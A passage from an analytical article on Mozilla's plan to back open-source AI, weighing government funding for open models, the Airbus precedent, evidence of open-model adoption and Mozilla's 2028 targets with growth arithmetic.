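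He doesn't say how much any of them has committed, but some had announced large sums for AI computing before his article. Canada set aside 2 billion Canadian dollars in its 2024 budget, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, Canada's money would last about two weeks and the EU's about seven months. Neither sum is reserved for open models, and both will take years to spend.

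Still, if the EU spent a tenth of its fund on training open models, that would be about 17 times Mozilla's AI budget for 2026.

Agreeing on how to spend it would be harder. France favours Mistral, Canada favours Cohere, and each government will want jobs and data centres at home. The governments would also have to decide who controls a shared model and whether to release it if it could help attackers. European governments have done something similar before. France and West Germany launched Airbus in 1970 to challenge American aircraft makers, and Britain and Spain later joined them. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. An AI project that took 33 years would be too slow, but Airbus shows that pooled public money can change a market that private companies dominate.

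Surman's evidence that open source is already winning is less convincing. He cites a study in which open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. But Chinese models account for much of that use, and he wants an alternative to China's labs as well as Silicon Valley's.

He also cites research that values open-source software at $8.8 trillion, roughly what companies would pay if each had to replace the open-source programs it uses. Writing the programs once would cost only about $4 billion, according to the same research. The difference is a good argument for sharing software, because many people can use the same code at little extra cost. The argument also applies to a model's weights, but not to the computing needed to run them.

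Mozilla would have to contribute mostly experience, contacts and data such as Common Voice to such a coalition. It is better placed to persuade governments to cooperate than to pay for the result.

### Mozilla's targets for 2028

Mozilla set itself these targets in its portfolio strategy:

| Measure | 2025 baseline | 2028 target |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from sources other than search | About $90 million | Growth of 20% a year |
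| Organisations earning over $25 million a year from outside | 1 | At least 3 |
| Operating organisations with a flagship AI offering | 40% | 100% |
| Royalties and dividends paid to Mozilla.org | $24 million | Growth of 10% a year |

Three years of growth at 20% would bring revenue from other sources to:

$90 million × 1.2³ = about $156 million

This is close to the $164 million that the 2024 accounts suggest. At the same growth rate, Mozilla wouldn't match Google's $486 million until about 2035.

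Mozilla needs about $108 million in 2026 to be on course for its target, but it doesn't appear to have published a figure for this year. Mozilla excludes investment returns and royalties from the measure, so the sale of Fiddler won't count. It includes Thunderbird's revenue and the Foundation's donations and grants, so Mozilla could move towards the target by raising more from donors, without selling anything new.

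The second target looks harder. Mozilla needs two more organisations to pass $25 million, and none of the candidates seems close. The Foundation received $6.5 million in donations and grants in 2024. Mozilla.ai is still looking for a product that enough customers will pay for, and the Data Collective has said it passed a revenue target but hasn't disclosed the figure. Thunderbird may have the best chance because it already has millions of users and many donors, but its paid service is new.

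Mozilla has made its most visible progress on flagship AI offerings. The 40% baseline probably meant two of the five organisations it had in 2025. Firefox now has Smart Window, Mozilla.ai has Otari, the Data Collective exists to supply data for AI, and Thunderbird has been experimenting with an assistant. However, Mozilla decides what counts as a flagship, and an unpopular product could qualify as long as it advanced the Manifesto and Mozilla tracked its impact.

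None of these targets measures whether OpenAI or Anthropic has lost any power. Mozilla accurately writes that progress on them would indicate "a more sustainable Mozilla". CNBC reports that Surman's larger aim is for Mozilla to be funding a "mainstream" open-source AI ecosystem for developers by 2028, but he doesn't seem to have set a number for it. In July, Mozilla estimated that open models earned 4% of AI revenue, and a target for that share would test the plan much more directly.
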